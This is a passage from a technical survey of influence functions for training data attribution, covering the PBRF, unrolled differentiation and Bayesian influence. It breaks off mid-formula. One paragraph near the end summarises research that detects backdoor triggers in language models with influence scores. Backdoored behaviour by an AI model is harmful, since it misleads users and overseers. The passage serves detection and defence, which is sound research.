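This is not an exact replication, because they calculated influence for the last layer only and, after removing an example, retrained only that layer. As with Koh and Liang's Inception model, freezing the earlier layers leaves a nearly convex problem, however deep the network is. Freezing them removed much of the difficulty that depth might cause, so the absence of a trend is only weak evidence about influence over all the parameters. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their correlations fell sharply with network size, as in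 the earlier study.

Epifano and colleagues' criticism of the retraining procedure is stronger. Basu and colleagues had found that warm and cold starts gave similar parameters and similar correlations. Epifano and colleagues tracked the query's loss during a warm start. On Iris it settled smoothly, but on MNIST it fluctuated, which they take as a sign that the model had left its original minimum. If so, the retraining no longer measures the local change that the derivative describes. They conclude that, because the tests are flawed, there is no evidence that influence functions give inaccurate explanations, though by the same reasoning there would be no evidence that the explanations are accurate either.

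### What each measure of agreement rewards

Studies disagree partly because they score the match in different ways. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so a few large effects can dominate it. Spearman rank correlation uses only the order of the effects, so it counts a swap between two tiny effects as much as a swap between two large ones. Suppose that removing each of five examples changes a loss by 10, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, and a method predicts 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.80 because the method predicts the one large effect correctly, but the Spearman correlation is zero because the method reverses the order of the other four.

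The right measure of accuracy depends on how the estimates will be used. This method is excellent for finding the training example that did most to cause an error, but useless for ranking the rest. Estimates can also have a high rank correlation and still be inaccurate, as Epifano and colleagues show with two experiments in which the correlation was about 0.85. In one, the predictions followed the true effects except in scale, and in the other they were often far off.

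The linear datamodeling score tests sums of influences instead of single ones. For one query and random training subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$, each often half the data, it is

$$\rho\left(\Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\mathcal I_f(z_i)\Big\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \big\{\bar f(S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{M}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation and $\bar f(S_j)$ is the query's loss, averaged over models trained on $S_j$ with different random seeds. The final figure is an average over queries. Removing half the data has a much larger effect than removing one example, so training noise does less damage. It still lowers the score if each subset has only a few models, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a correction for this.

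The linear datamodeling score adds up the estimated influence of every example in a subset, so one bad value can sharply lower it, as Wang and colleagues point out. If a method estimates the influence of 99 of 100 examples perfectly but gives one example of average importance a value larger than all the others combined, the rank correlation over single examples is still 0.98. For random halves of the data, however, the predicted order depends mainly on whether a half contains that example, and the linear datamodeling score drops to about 0.5 even if the true effects add up.

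The linear datamodeling score also relies on adding up individual scores, so it can miss effects that depend on combinations of training data. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with two pairs of data groups, in which a model succeeds only if its training data include a group from each pair. All four groups are equally important, so if they get equal scores, any two have the same total. But four of the six possible choices of two groups succeed and the other two fail, and equal totals can't predict which ones succeed. A low linear datamodeling score may therefore be caused by adding the individual scores together rather than by problems with the scores themselves.

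### Tests on more recent networks

*Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) reports two of these measures for the same network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. For the 30 training images each method ranked highest, the Pearson correlation with leave-one-out retraining was 0.33 for Koh and Liang's method and 0.35 for EK-FAC. The two methods' linear datamodeling scores were only 0.009 and 0.042. The estimates therefore contained some information about the top-ranked images but almost none about random subsets, whose effect depends on tens of thousands of ordinary images. This fits the poor results Basu and colleagues got for images in the 30th percentile. Methods that follow the training run did better on both measures, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.75 and scores of 0.21 to 0.27.

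Yet Zhu and Cangelosi report much higher linear datamodeling scores for influence functions. They trained on 100 random halves of each data set and averaged over 2,000 queries. The score was 0.50 for a simple network on MNIST, 0.46 for a ResNet-50 on flower photographs and 0.43 for a ViT-B/16, an image transformer, on food photographs. Scores fall only modestly with network size, and their ResNet-50 scores far higher than the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The two studies differ in data, training and probably solver settings, so network size alone is a poor predictor of how well influence functions will work.

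Li and colleagues, who developed LoRIF, ran the most careful recent test for single examples. They trained GPT-2 on 1,024 Wikipedia passages, then trained it again without each of 50 randomly chosen passages in turn. They repeated this with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 runs in all. Within each seed, the runs shared the same initial parameters and the same batches, except that one batch lacked the removed passage. This pairing cancels much of the noise that spoiled earlier comparisons, and averaging over seeds reduces it further.

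Over 487 queries, the rank correlation between the averaged influence scores and the averaged effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA. Both are well below the best results on small networks, but those came from top-ranked examples, whereas these passages were a random sample. Noise that remained after averaging over 50 seeds may also account for some of the gap. With only 1,024 passages, each removal also took away about a thousand times as much of the training weight as removing one ImageNet image would.

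Li and colleagues also removed groups of passages, chosen by score, from the full set of 232,585. Removing the 128 passages that LoRIF ranked as most helpful to a query raised the query's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, by 0.87 on average. Removing the 128 ranked as most harmful lowered it by 0.07. When they removed a quarter of the data, perplexity rose by 13.1 for the most helpful passages and fell by 4.2 for the most harmful. Models trained on less data also took fewer training steps, but this cannot explain the opposite signs, since both groups were the same size. The test used only ten queries. It shows that the passages at the two ends of the ranking help or harm as predicted, but not that the scores predict how much each passage matters.

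## The different question that damped influence estimates answer

Bae and colleagues argued that when influence estimates correlate poorly with retraining, they are accurate estimates of something else rather than inaccurate ones. They compared leave-one-out retraining with the calculation that researchers run on neural networks in practice, split the difference into five parts, and measured each part.

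### Five steps from retraining to the estimate

Let $\theta^0$ be the parameters before training and $\theta^s$ the parameters at which training stopped, which need not be a minimum. The first row of the table is retraining from scratch, each later row changes one thing from the row before, and the last row is the influence estimate. As before, setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ removes the example $z$, and $\Delta=\theta-\theta^s$.

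| Procedure | Objective | Start | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$ | $\theta^0$ | |
| Warm start | $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$ | $\theta^s$ | Warm-start gap |
| Damped warm start | $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ | $\theta^s$ | Proximity gap |
| PBRF | $\bar D(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ | $\theta^s$ | Non-convergence gap |
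| Linearised PBRF | $\frac12\Delta^{\top}(G+\lambda I)\Delta+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\theta^s)^{\top}\Delta$ | $\theta^s$ | Linearisation error |
| Influence estimate | The same, solved approximately | | Solver error |

The warm-start gap arises because a model can often fit its data in many ways. Suppose the restaurant has only two records, a dry delivery of 30 minutes and a rainy one of 40. Training from zero fits both with a basic time of 30 and a rain supplement of 10. If the dry delivery is then deleted, a warm start changes nothing, because the model already fits the remaining record. A cold start uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters down the slope of the risk. It raises both parameters from zero at the same rate until they add up to 40. Both end at 20, so the model predicts 20 minutes for a dry delivery instead of 30. The influence estimate agrees with the warm start,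 because a perfectly fitted example has a gradient of zero. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) therefore compares influence to fine-tuning near the final parameters, not to training from scratch.

The proximity gap comes from damping. Adding $\lambda$ to every curvature has the same effect as adding a term to the training objective that penalizes distance from $\theta^s$, so a damped estimate describes retraining with that penalty. For quadratic risks, stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect, so a damped estimate also resembles a warm start that runs for only a few steps.

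The non-convergence gap appears when training stops before the minimum. Further training would then move the parameters even if no example were removed. Bae and colleagues consider this movement a nuisance and argue that an estimate without it may be more useful than retraining. The PBRF (proximal Bregman response function) excludes it by replacing the risk with $\bar D$, a penalty on changes in the model's predictions.

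The linearisation error comes from approximating the effect of a finite change of weight with a straight line, and the solver error comes from computing the inverse product inaccurately. Bae and colleagues call only these two "errors" and call the other three "gaps", because each of the three is the difference between the answers to two different questions.

### Building the PBRF

The PBRF gives the parameters that minimise

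$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(h(x_i,\theta),h(x_i,\theta^s)\big)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2,$$

where $h(x_i,\theta)$ is the model's output on training example $i$. The middle term changes the weight of $z$, and the last one penalises movement of the parameters. The first term is $\bar D(\theta)$, the average of a Bregman divergence over the training data.

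A tangent to a convex curve never lies above the curve, and a Bregman divergence is the height of the curve above one of its tangents. Here the curve is the loss on example $i$ as a function $\ell_i$ of the output, and the tangent touches it at the current output $u^s$:

$$D_i(u,u^s)=\ell_i(u)-\ell_i(u^s)-\nabla\ell_i(u^s)^{\top}(u-u^s).$$

The divergence is zero at $u=u^s$ and never negative. For half the squared error it is $\tfrac12(u-u^s)^2$, which depends only on the change in the prediction because the target cancels. For cross-entropy it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In both cases, minimising $\bar D$ amounts to training on the model's own current predictions instead of the real labels.

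When $\epsilon=0$, only the two penalties remain, and both are zero at $\theta^s$. The trained parameters therefore minimize this objective even if they don't minimize the risk, and when $\lambda$ is positive they are its only minimum. This provides the unique minimum that the classical derivation starts from, without requiring that training has converged or that the risk has a unique minimum.

The derivative now follows from the same steps as before. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, work through them in detail. If $u_i$ is the output on example $i$ at $\theta$ and $J_i$ contains its first derivatives, the gradient of the objective is zero when

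$$\frac1n\sum_iJ_i^{\top}\left[\nabla\ell_i(u_i)-\nabla\ell_i(u_i^s)\right]+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\theta)+\lambda(\theta-\theta^s)=0.$$

Both $J_i$ and the bracket depend on $\theta$. Differentiating the bracket gives the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. Differentiating $J_i$ gives the curvature of the outputs multiplied by the bracket, which is zero at $\theta^s$. The part of the Hessian that the Gauss-Newton matrix omits is thus exactly zero for this objective, and the implicit function theorem gives

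$$\left.\frac{d\theta_{\text{PBRF}}}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s).$$

This is the damped Gauss-Newton influence formula. Bae and colleagues also derive it by treating the outputs as linear in the parameters and the loss as quadratic in the outputs. This gives the fifth objective in the table, which is minimized at $\Delta=-\epsilon(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s)$. Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix are exactly right for the PBRF, though they look like compromises if the goal is to predict retraining.

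### Stopping the three-point regression early

We can compare these quantities in the regression on $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,6)$, whose best slope is 1.643. Suppose training stops at a slope of 1.5, and we then remove $(1,1)$ without damping.

| Procedure | Change in slope |
|---|---:|
| Train to convergence without $(1,1)$ | +0.192 |
| Train to convergence on all three points | +0.143 |
| PBRF | +0.0385 |
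| Influence estimate | +0.0357 |

Most of the 0.192 has nothing to do with $(1,1)$, because further training on all three points would have raised the slope by 0.143 anyway. For the PBRF, the current predictions of 1.5, 3 and 4.5 take the place of the targets, so the objective is

$$\frac13\left[7(\theta-1.5)^2-\frac12(1-\theta)^2\right],$$

which is lowest at $\theta=20/13$, or 1.538. The influence estimate uses the gradient of $(1,1)$ at the stopped slope, which is 0.5, and the curvature $14/3$. It falls 7% short of the PBRF, for the same reason as in the converged regression. Judged against full retraining, however, it appears to miss more than four fifths of the effect.

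The risk is convex and there is no damping, so there is no warm-start gap or proximity gap. The non-convergence gap is 0.154 and the linearisation error is 0.0027.

### What the experiments found

Bae and colleagues ran the same comparison on models ranging from logistic regression to a small transformer. They trained each model on its full data set, then removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. The cold start used the original initial parameters and batch order. It ran for 1.5 times the original number of epochs to match the other procedures, which continued from $\theta^s$ for half the original number. For each step, they measured the average distance between the two models' outputs on the training data.

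| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression, cancer records | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multilayer perceptron, clothing images | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.40 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
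| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

The three gaps account for nearly all of the mismatch in the neural networks, although their shares vary between networks. AlexNet, an image network, had almost converged, so its mismatch came from the warm start. The transformer, the only language model tested, had trained for only ten epochs and had the largest non-convergence gap. It was also the only model in the table with a sizeable linearisation error.

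A small distance between the estimate and the PBRF is not enough to show that the estimate is good. Removing one example from thousands hardly changes a model under the PBRF, so even a prediction of no change would be close. In the stopped regression, that prediction would be off by 0.0385, only a quarter of the non-convergence gap.

Correlation is a better test because a prediction of no change cannot score well on it. The next table compares influence estimates with the actual changes in test loss for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation, then the rank correlation.

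| Network | PBRF | Warm start | Cold start |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

The contrast is far too large to be chance, even with so few removals. The individual figures for retraining are less reliable. A few extreme values probably produced the perceptron's −0.55, and the rank correlation for the same data is 0.01, so the negative figure does not mean that influence gets the order backwards. LeNet's 0.93 with the PBRF also depends on a few large effects, since the rank correlation is only 0.52.

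To make retraining a fairer test, Bae and colleagues continued training twice, once on all the data and once without the example, and added the difference between the two sets of parameters to $\theta^s$. For perceptrons on four data sets, this raised the Pearson correlation with influence from 0.05–0.44 to 0.52–0.92. The PBRF still did better on every data set, with correlations of 0.85–0.98. The influence estimates used the ordinary Hessian, so their agreement with the PBRF does not depend on the Gauss-Newton matrix. The result for continued training is perhaps the most encouraging in the paper, because the method uses the real training labels and still agrees fairly well with influence.

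### The disagreements with the fragility study

Basu and colleagues had attributed much of the mismatch to depth and width. Bae and colleagues varied the depth of a perceptron from 1 to 15 layers and found no strong relationship between depth and any of the five parts. Widening the perceptron from 16 to 8,192 units reduced the linearisation error, consistent with earlier findings that wide networks behave more like linear functions of their parameters.

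Both results on width can be right because they concern different quantities. A wider network may follow the straight-line estimate more closely near its trained parameters and still have more ways to fit the data, which would make retraining harder to predict. The disagreement over depth is harder to resolve. Basu and colleagues measured correlations for the most influential examples, while Bae and colleagues measured output distances for random examples, and neither group separated the effect of depth from the effects of other properties that change with it.

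They also disagree about the warm start. Basu and colleagues accepted it as a substitute for retraining from scratch because the two gave similar results. In Bae and colleagues' results, the warm-start gap is the largest or second-largest part of the discrepancy for every neural network in the table above, although their cold start used the same initial parameters and batch order as the original run, which should have kept the gap small. The choice of examples may partly explain the disagreement, since removing a highly influential example can have an effect large enough to stand out from the differences between runs.

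The two studies agree on weight decay. Raising it made the risk closer to convex and reduced all five parts of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues point out that earlier tests often relied on strong weight decay or very long training to make retraining results match influence estimates, and that engineers don't usually train networks that way.

### Whether the PBRF is the right target

An obvious objection is that this comparison is circular. Bae and colleagues constructed the PBRF by changing each part of retraining that the influence formula fails to reflect, so some agreement is guaranteed. The formula is the derivative of the PBRF, and both use the same parameters and damping. The experiments could have shown disagreement only if the linear approximation was inaccurate for a weight change of $1/n$ or the solver was inaccurate. With thousands of training examples, removing one is a very small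 change, so it is not surprising that the linear approximation held.

Damping makes the objection more serious. Bae and colleagues found that more damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. An engineer can therefore improve agreement with the PBRF by increasing the damping, even though this moves the PBRF further from retraining, so that agreement cannot be used to choose the amount of damping. In the stopped regression, damping of 100 brings the influence estimate to within 0.3% of the PBRF, but both predict a change in slope of only 0.0016.

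The PBRF is still useful for testing the calculation. It is well defined even for a network that has not converged, and it avoids much of the noise of retraining, so researchers can see whether a new solver or a correction for groups helps. Choi and colleagues tested methods this way, computing the PBRF once for each of 100 removed groups and reusing the resulting parameters for 100 queries and every method they compared. A high score in their comparison means that a method approximates the PBRF well, but it doesn't measure how well the method would predict a model trained without the group.

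For some purposes, the PBRF is the wrong quantity to estimate, even if the estimate is accurate. Suppose training in the three-point regression stops at a slope of 1.9. Under the PBRF, removing $(2,2)$ changes the slope by 0.36 and removing $(3,6)$ changes it by $-0.18$, so $(2,2)$ appears more important. If we instead train to convergence with and without each point, the changes are 0.26 and $-0.64$, so $(3,6)$ is more important. The line happens to pass close to $(3,6)$ when training stops, so that point has little effect on the slope at that moment, even though it is the main reason the slope rises above 1.

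The restaurant's dry delivery shows the same problem after training has converged. Removing it has no effect under the PBRF because the model has already learned it perfectly, but a model trained from scratch without it would predict 20 minutes instead of 30. The cold start is the relevant comparison for someone who wants to know whether a model would have learned something without a certain document, or whether to drop a data source before the next training run.

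*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different local target for users who have downloaded a finished model but have neither the training algorithm nor any earlier checkpoints. These users can measure how sensitive the finished model is to an example, but not what the example contributed during training. To measure this sensitivity, Wei and colleagues propose training the model further with and without the example and averaging the difference over random orders of the data. This resembles the two-stage comparison above and, unlike the PBRF, keeps the real labels.

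In the regression stopped at 1.5, training to convergence in this way gives a difference of 0.0495, compared with 0.0385 for the PBRF. The PBRF is smaller because it fixes the pull of $(1,1)$ at its current strength, whereas further training would raise the line and increase that pull. Wei and colleagues derive a more general influence formula that allows for this. In the notation used here, the change in the parameters is approximately

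$$-\epsilon(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\left[\nabla L(z,\theta^s)+C_z\,\Delta_{\text{all}}\right],$$

where $C_z$ is the curvature of the loss on $z$ and $\Delta_{\text{all}}$ is the movement that further training on all the data would cause. The added term is the one that Koh and Liang dropped in their argument for models that have not converged. It raises the estimate for $(1,1)$ from 0.0357 to 0.0459.

Wei and colleagues then compared the estimates of eight methods, including standard influence functions, with the effects of further training on tabular, image and text data. Methods based on gradient similarity sometimes did well at first, but became less accurate as training continued. Influence functions were more stable, but never as accurate as gradient similarity at its best. A close match with the PBRF therefore does not guarantee the best estimates of the effects of even a modest amount of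 real training.

### Where the PBRF is enough

Many uses require only a list of examples that strongly affect the current model. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the images in a small MNIST training set and ranked the images by self-influence. Checking the top 20% by PBRF self-influence found over 80% of the wrong labels, and the influence estimates also worked well. The only baseline was checking images at random, and ranking by training loss is often competitive, so the experiment shows that the PBRF is adequate for this task but not that it is necessary.

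Influence scores need even less accuracy when they are used only as relative weights. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, control a language model's output by shifting its internal activations towards those produced by examples of a concept. Earlier versions of this technique weighted every example equally, but theirs gives more weight to examples with high influence on the concept. They standardise the scores within each layer before turning them into weights, so the absolute size of the predicted effects does not matter. The method outperformed existing methods of the same type at reducing toxic text, introducing chosen objects and making answers more truthful. Dixon and colleagues interpret their scores through the PBRF and make no claim about retraining.

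*Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the PBRF to edits of the links in a graph. It justifies using the PBRF by noting that in non-convex models, the initial parameters can affect the outcome of retraining more than the data do.

*Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using $\beta$-divergences* (2026) agrees that influence functions often approximate the PBRF well, but finds no universal consensus on how to interpret them in neural networks. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) objects to relying on the final parameters at all, because an example may have shaped the model early in training even if its gradient at the end shows little sign of this. The PBRF shares this limitation, since its objective includes the final model and the training data but not the path of training.

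## Randomness in training and differentiation through the training run

The influence formula and the PBRF both start from one trained model. But that model is one draw from the distribution that random initial parameters and data order produce, and removing an example shifts the whole distribution.

### When the noise is larger than the effect

Suppose a query's loss varies between runs on the same data with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing one training example lowers the average loss by 0.001. We would learn almost nothing about the effect from comparing one run with the example to one run without it. We would need about 20,000 runs on each data set to make the measured effect twice its standard error.

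Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that poor agreement with leave-one-out retraining does not necessarily mean influence functions are inaccurate, because the effect of removing one example is tiny compared with the variation between training runs. Results from Bae and colleagues support this. In neural networks, the linear datamodeling score of every method they tested dropped sharply when each retrained model lacked only one example. In linear and logistic regression solved exactly, where runs do not vary, the score of influence functions rose as the number of removed examples fell, and it was high even when only one was removed. Networks differ from regressions in other ways too, but the regression results show that an effect is not hard to predict just because it is small.

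Even a perfect method cannot predict noise. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\left[(\hat f-f)^2\right]=\left(\hat f-\mathbb E[f]\right)^2+\operatorname{Var}(f),$$

where $f$ is the outcome of retraining on the changed data. A better method can reduce only the first part. The second disappears if we fix the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice. The question is then how this particular model would have turned out with different data, instead of how a new model would turn out on average.

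Explaining one model's mistake requires the effect of reweighting on that particular training run, while cleaning data for the next run requires the average effect over random seeds. Bae and colleagues prefer the average because the effect on a single run can be idiosyncratic. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging perfect single-model predictions over many seeds would also give the average effect, whereas a perfect prediction of the average would not tell us the effect on any single model.

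### Differentiating through each training step

If we fix the random choices, training is a long sequence of updates, and we can differentiate through the whole sequence. This is called unrolling, or unrolled differentiation. It doesn't require the model to have converged or the loss to have a unique minimum.

Suppose stochastic gradient descent uses batches of $B$ examples and a step size $\eta_t$ at step $t$. Let $r_t=d\theta_t/d\epsilon$ be the response of the parameters at that step to extra weight on example $z$. Differentiating one update gives

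$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,r_t-\eta_t\frac nB\,\delta_t\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t),\qquad r_0=0.$$

Here $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's average loss, and $\delta_t$ is 1 if the batch contains $z$ and 0 otherwise. The first term carries forward the effect of earlier steps, and the second adds a new contribution whenever $z$ appears. The factor $n/B$ compensates for $z$ appearing in only a fraction $B/n$ of the batches.

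In one dimension, with full batches, a curvature of 0.1, a step size of 0.1 and a constant gradient $g$, each step multiplies the response by 0.99 and subtracts $0.1g$. After $T$ steps,

$$r_T=-\frac{g}{0.1}\left(1-0.99^T\right).$$

The influence formula gives $-10g$. The response reaches 63% of this value after 100 steps, 87% after 200 and 99% after about 460. Stopping the LiSSA series early leaves a similar shortfall. Along a flatter direction, with curvature 0.001, the response reaches only 1% of the formula's value for that direction after 100 steps and takes about 46,000 steps to reach 99%.

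The recursion also accounts for when the model saw an example. If the curvature is 0.1, 37% of a change made to the parameters at the first of 100 steps remains at the end. If the curvature is 5, each later step halves the change, and almost nothing remains.

The three-point regression shows how much the training path can matter. Gradient descent starts at a slope of zero, takes very small steps, and stops at a slope of 1.5. Training again without $(1,1)$ for the same number of steps raises the final slope by 0.0171. Unrolling predicts 0.0170, but the influence formula predicts 0.0357, about twice the true effect. The point $(1,1)$ pulls the slope up while it is below 1 and down once it is above 1, but the influence formula uses only the pull at the end of training.

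Unrolling is still a first-order estimate, so it can miss a sudden change. In the restaurant with only two records, training from zero eventually fits both deliveries as long as the dry one has any positive weight. The derivative at full weight therefore approaches zero as training continues. But at a weight of exactly zero, the predicted time for a dry delivery drops from 30 minutes to 20. Unrolling misses this drop because it happens far from the weight at which we take the derivative.

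There are two ways to run the calculation. Forward, we update $r_t$ alongside the parameters, with one Hessian-vector product per step and no stored history. This gives the effect of one example, or one fixed group, on every query. Backward, we start from the query's gradient at the end, $v_T=\nabla f(\theta_T)$, and repeat

$$v_t=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,v_{t+1}.$$

Whenever $z$ appears in a batch, we add $-\eta_t\frac nB v_{t+1}^{\top}\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$ to its influence. One backward pass through the training run computes every training example's influence on one query, but it needs the parameters from every step, in reverse order.

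### Influence on the whole distribution

Mlodozeniec and colleagues define an example's distributional influence as the difference between the distribution of a measurement over training runs that include the example and its distribution over runs that leave it out. The definition doesn't specify how to measure this difference. One can compare the means or the variances, or compare the full distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

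Suppose a model predicts 10 after every training run, but without a certain example it predicts 5 after half the runs and 15 after the other half. The example has no influence on the mean prediction, but removing it raises the variance from 0 to 25. The 2-Wasserstein distance between the distributions of predictions with and without the example is 5.

In a regression with a single input variable, removing the example labelled $x_{30}$ shifted the average prediction at a test point the most. But $x_{31}$ was the most influential by the Wasserstein distance, because removing it made the predictions vary much more from run to run, even though it shifted their average only modestly. Ranking examples by average effect would miss this increase in variability, which matters to an engineer who wants repeated training runs to give consistent results.

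To estimate these changes without retraining, one trains several models on the full data, computes each model's response, and shifts its parameters by $-1/n$ times that response. The shifted models approximate a sample from the new distribution. In a test on concrete-strength data, the shifted models were closer than the original models to models retrained on a subset, both in their means and in Wasserstein distance. A test on MNIST used influence functions instead of unrolling to pick training images whose removal should lower the variance of a measurement, and retraining without those images did lower it.

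These demonstrations are small. The method also moves each model only slightly, so it may fail if removing data would lead many training runs to a different minimum.

### When unrolling leads back to influence functions

In the one-dimensional example, the response converged to the influence value. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a general version of this that does not require a convex risk. It covers plain stochastic gradient descent with batches drawn independently from the same distribution, on runs whose parameters approach local minima (here, points with zero gradient and no negative curvature). The theorem has six further assumptions, and ordinary training can break each of them:

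| Assumption | An example of what breaks it |
|---|---|
| The Hessian of the risk and the gradient of the example's loss are bounded and Lipschitz continuous, so there is a limit to how fast they change | ReLU units, whose slope jumps at the kink |
| The step sizes are positive, with $\sum_t\eta_t=\infty$ and $\sum_t\eta_t^2<\infty$ | A constant step size |
| The parameters and the response stay bounded, with probability one | Cross-entropy without weight decay on data that the network can fit perfectly, where ever larger outputs keep lowering the loss |
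| At every local minimum, the example's gradient lies in the span of the Hessian, so it has no component along exactly flat directions | A flat direction along which this example's loss rises exactly as fast as the others' losses fall |
| Over all local minima, the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian stay above some fixed positive number | A set of minima along which the curvature fades gradually to zero |
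| In some compact neighbourhood of the minima, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps converges uniformly to them, and its distance from its endpoint, added up over time, has a finite bound | A loss shaped like $x^4$, near whose minimum descent is too slow |

Under these assumptions, the response almost surely approaches the set of vectors of the form

$$-H^{+}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)+u,\qquad Hu=0,$$

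where $\theta^*$ is a local minimum and $H^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the Hessian there. The first part is the influence formula. The second, $u$, lies along flat directions, depends on the history of the run, and may never settle. In generalised linear models it is zero throughout training.

Most real training runs don't meet the theorem's assumptions, even before we consider the table. Engineers usually train with momentum or Adam instead of plain gradient descent, shuffle the data once per epoch instead of drawing independent batches, and stop after a fixed number of steps. Stopping after a fixed number of steps probably matters most for influence estimates, because the response along a network's many nearly flat directions may still be far from its limit.

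The researchers checked the result on the concrete dataset. Late in training, the predictions of unrolling and influence functions correlated at about 0.9, and they agreed better when the steps were smaller. The part of the response that influence functions leave out hardly affected the predictions, because the measurement's gradient had almost no component along flat directions. This is encouraging for small regression networks, but the check compared two estimates with each other, not with the outcome of retraining.

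### Replacing the inverse Hessian with sampling

A second theorem in the paper models training as a draw from a Boltzmann distribution, in which a model's probability falls exponentially as its risk rises. In the limit where the probability concentrates on the global minima, influence functions give the best small shift for turning the distribution before an example is removed into the distribution after. The proof assumes that the removed example has the same loss at every global minimum, which excludes cases where removing it would make some minima more likely than others.

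Bayesian influence functions, developed by Kreer and colleagues, use a similar distribution to avoid inverting the Hessian at all. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, explain the method and adapt it for a different purpose. It draws parameters near the trained model from a density proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\beta R(\theta)-\frac\gamma2\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2\right),$$

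where $\beta$ sets how strongly the density favours low risk and $\gamma$ keeps the draws close to $\hat\theta$. If we add $\epsilon L(z,\theta)$ to the risk and differentiate the average of $f$ over this distribution, we get

$$\left.\frac{d\,\mathbb E[f]}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-\beta\operatorname{Cov}\left(L(z,\theta),f(\theta)\right).$$

The influence of $z$ is thus a covariance (the published definition omits the constant $\beta$). If a query's loss tends to rise and fall with the loss on $z$ as the parameters vary, extra weight on $z$ lowers the query's loss. When the risk is close to quadratic and the draws stay near $\hat\theta$, the expression reduces to the ordinary influence formula with damping $\gamma/\beta$.

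The draws come from running gradient descent with added noise and a pull back towards $\hat\theta$. At each draw, the method records the loss on every example of interest. It needs no gradients for individual examples, and flat directions cause no numerical trouble, but its estimates have sampling error. With 1,000 independent draws, an estimated correlation is typically off by about 0.03, which is enough to hide weak influences. Successive draws in the chain are not independent, so the error from 1,000 of them is usually larger.

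Lyons Keenan and colleagues use the method to detect backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. An input that activates a backdoor should be only weakly connected to a set of trusted examples. They replaced the covariance with a correlation because the losses on anomalous inputs varied so much that they could dominate the covariance. On language models, their method separated triggered inputs from clean ones with an AUC of at least 0.98. This is good evidence that the scores identify inputs that depend on the same parts of a model, but it does not test whether the scores predict the effect of removing data. Like the PBRF, the method explores only the neighbourhood of the final model.

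### Three ways to follow a training run

Exact unrolling, which differentiates through every training step, was long impractical for large networks. In 2024, Bae and colleagues knew of no case where it had been applied to a model with more than 300,000 parameters. TracIn, SOURCE and MAGIC, in that order, follow the training run increasingly closely.

TracIn is the simplest. A gradient step on $z$ changes the query's loss by roughly minus the step size times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these products at a few saved checkpoints:

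$$\sum_k\eta_k\,\nabla f(\theta_k)^{\top}\nabla L(z,\theta_k).$$

A positive score means that training on $z$ helped with the query. The sum does not account for how later steps may undo the effect of earlier ones. In the one-dimensional example, with both gradients equal to 1 and a checkpoint at every step, TracIn gives 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 1,000, while unrolling gives 6.3 and 10.

SOURCE keeps the correction for later steps but avoids computing it at each one. It divides training into segments and treats the Hessian and the example's gradient as having constant averages, $H_\ell$ and $g_\ell$, within each. It also treats the random variation at different steps as independent. If segment $\ell$ has $K_\ell$ steps of average size $\eta_\ell$, the response added during that segment is

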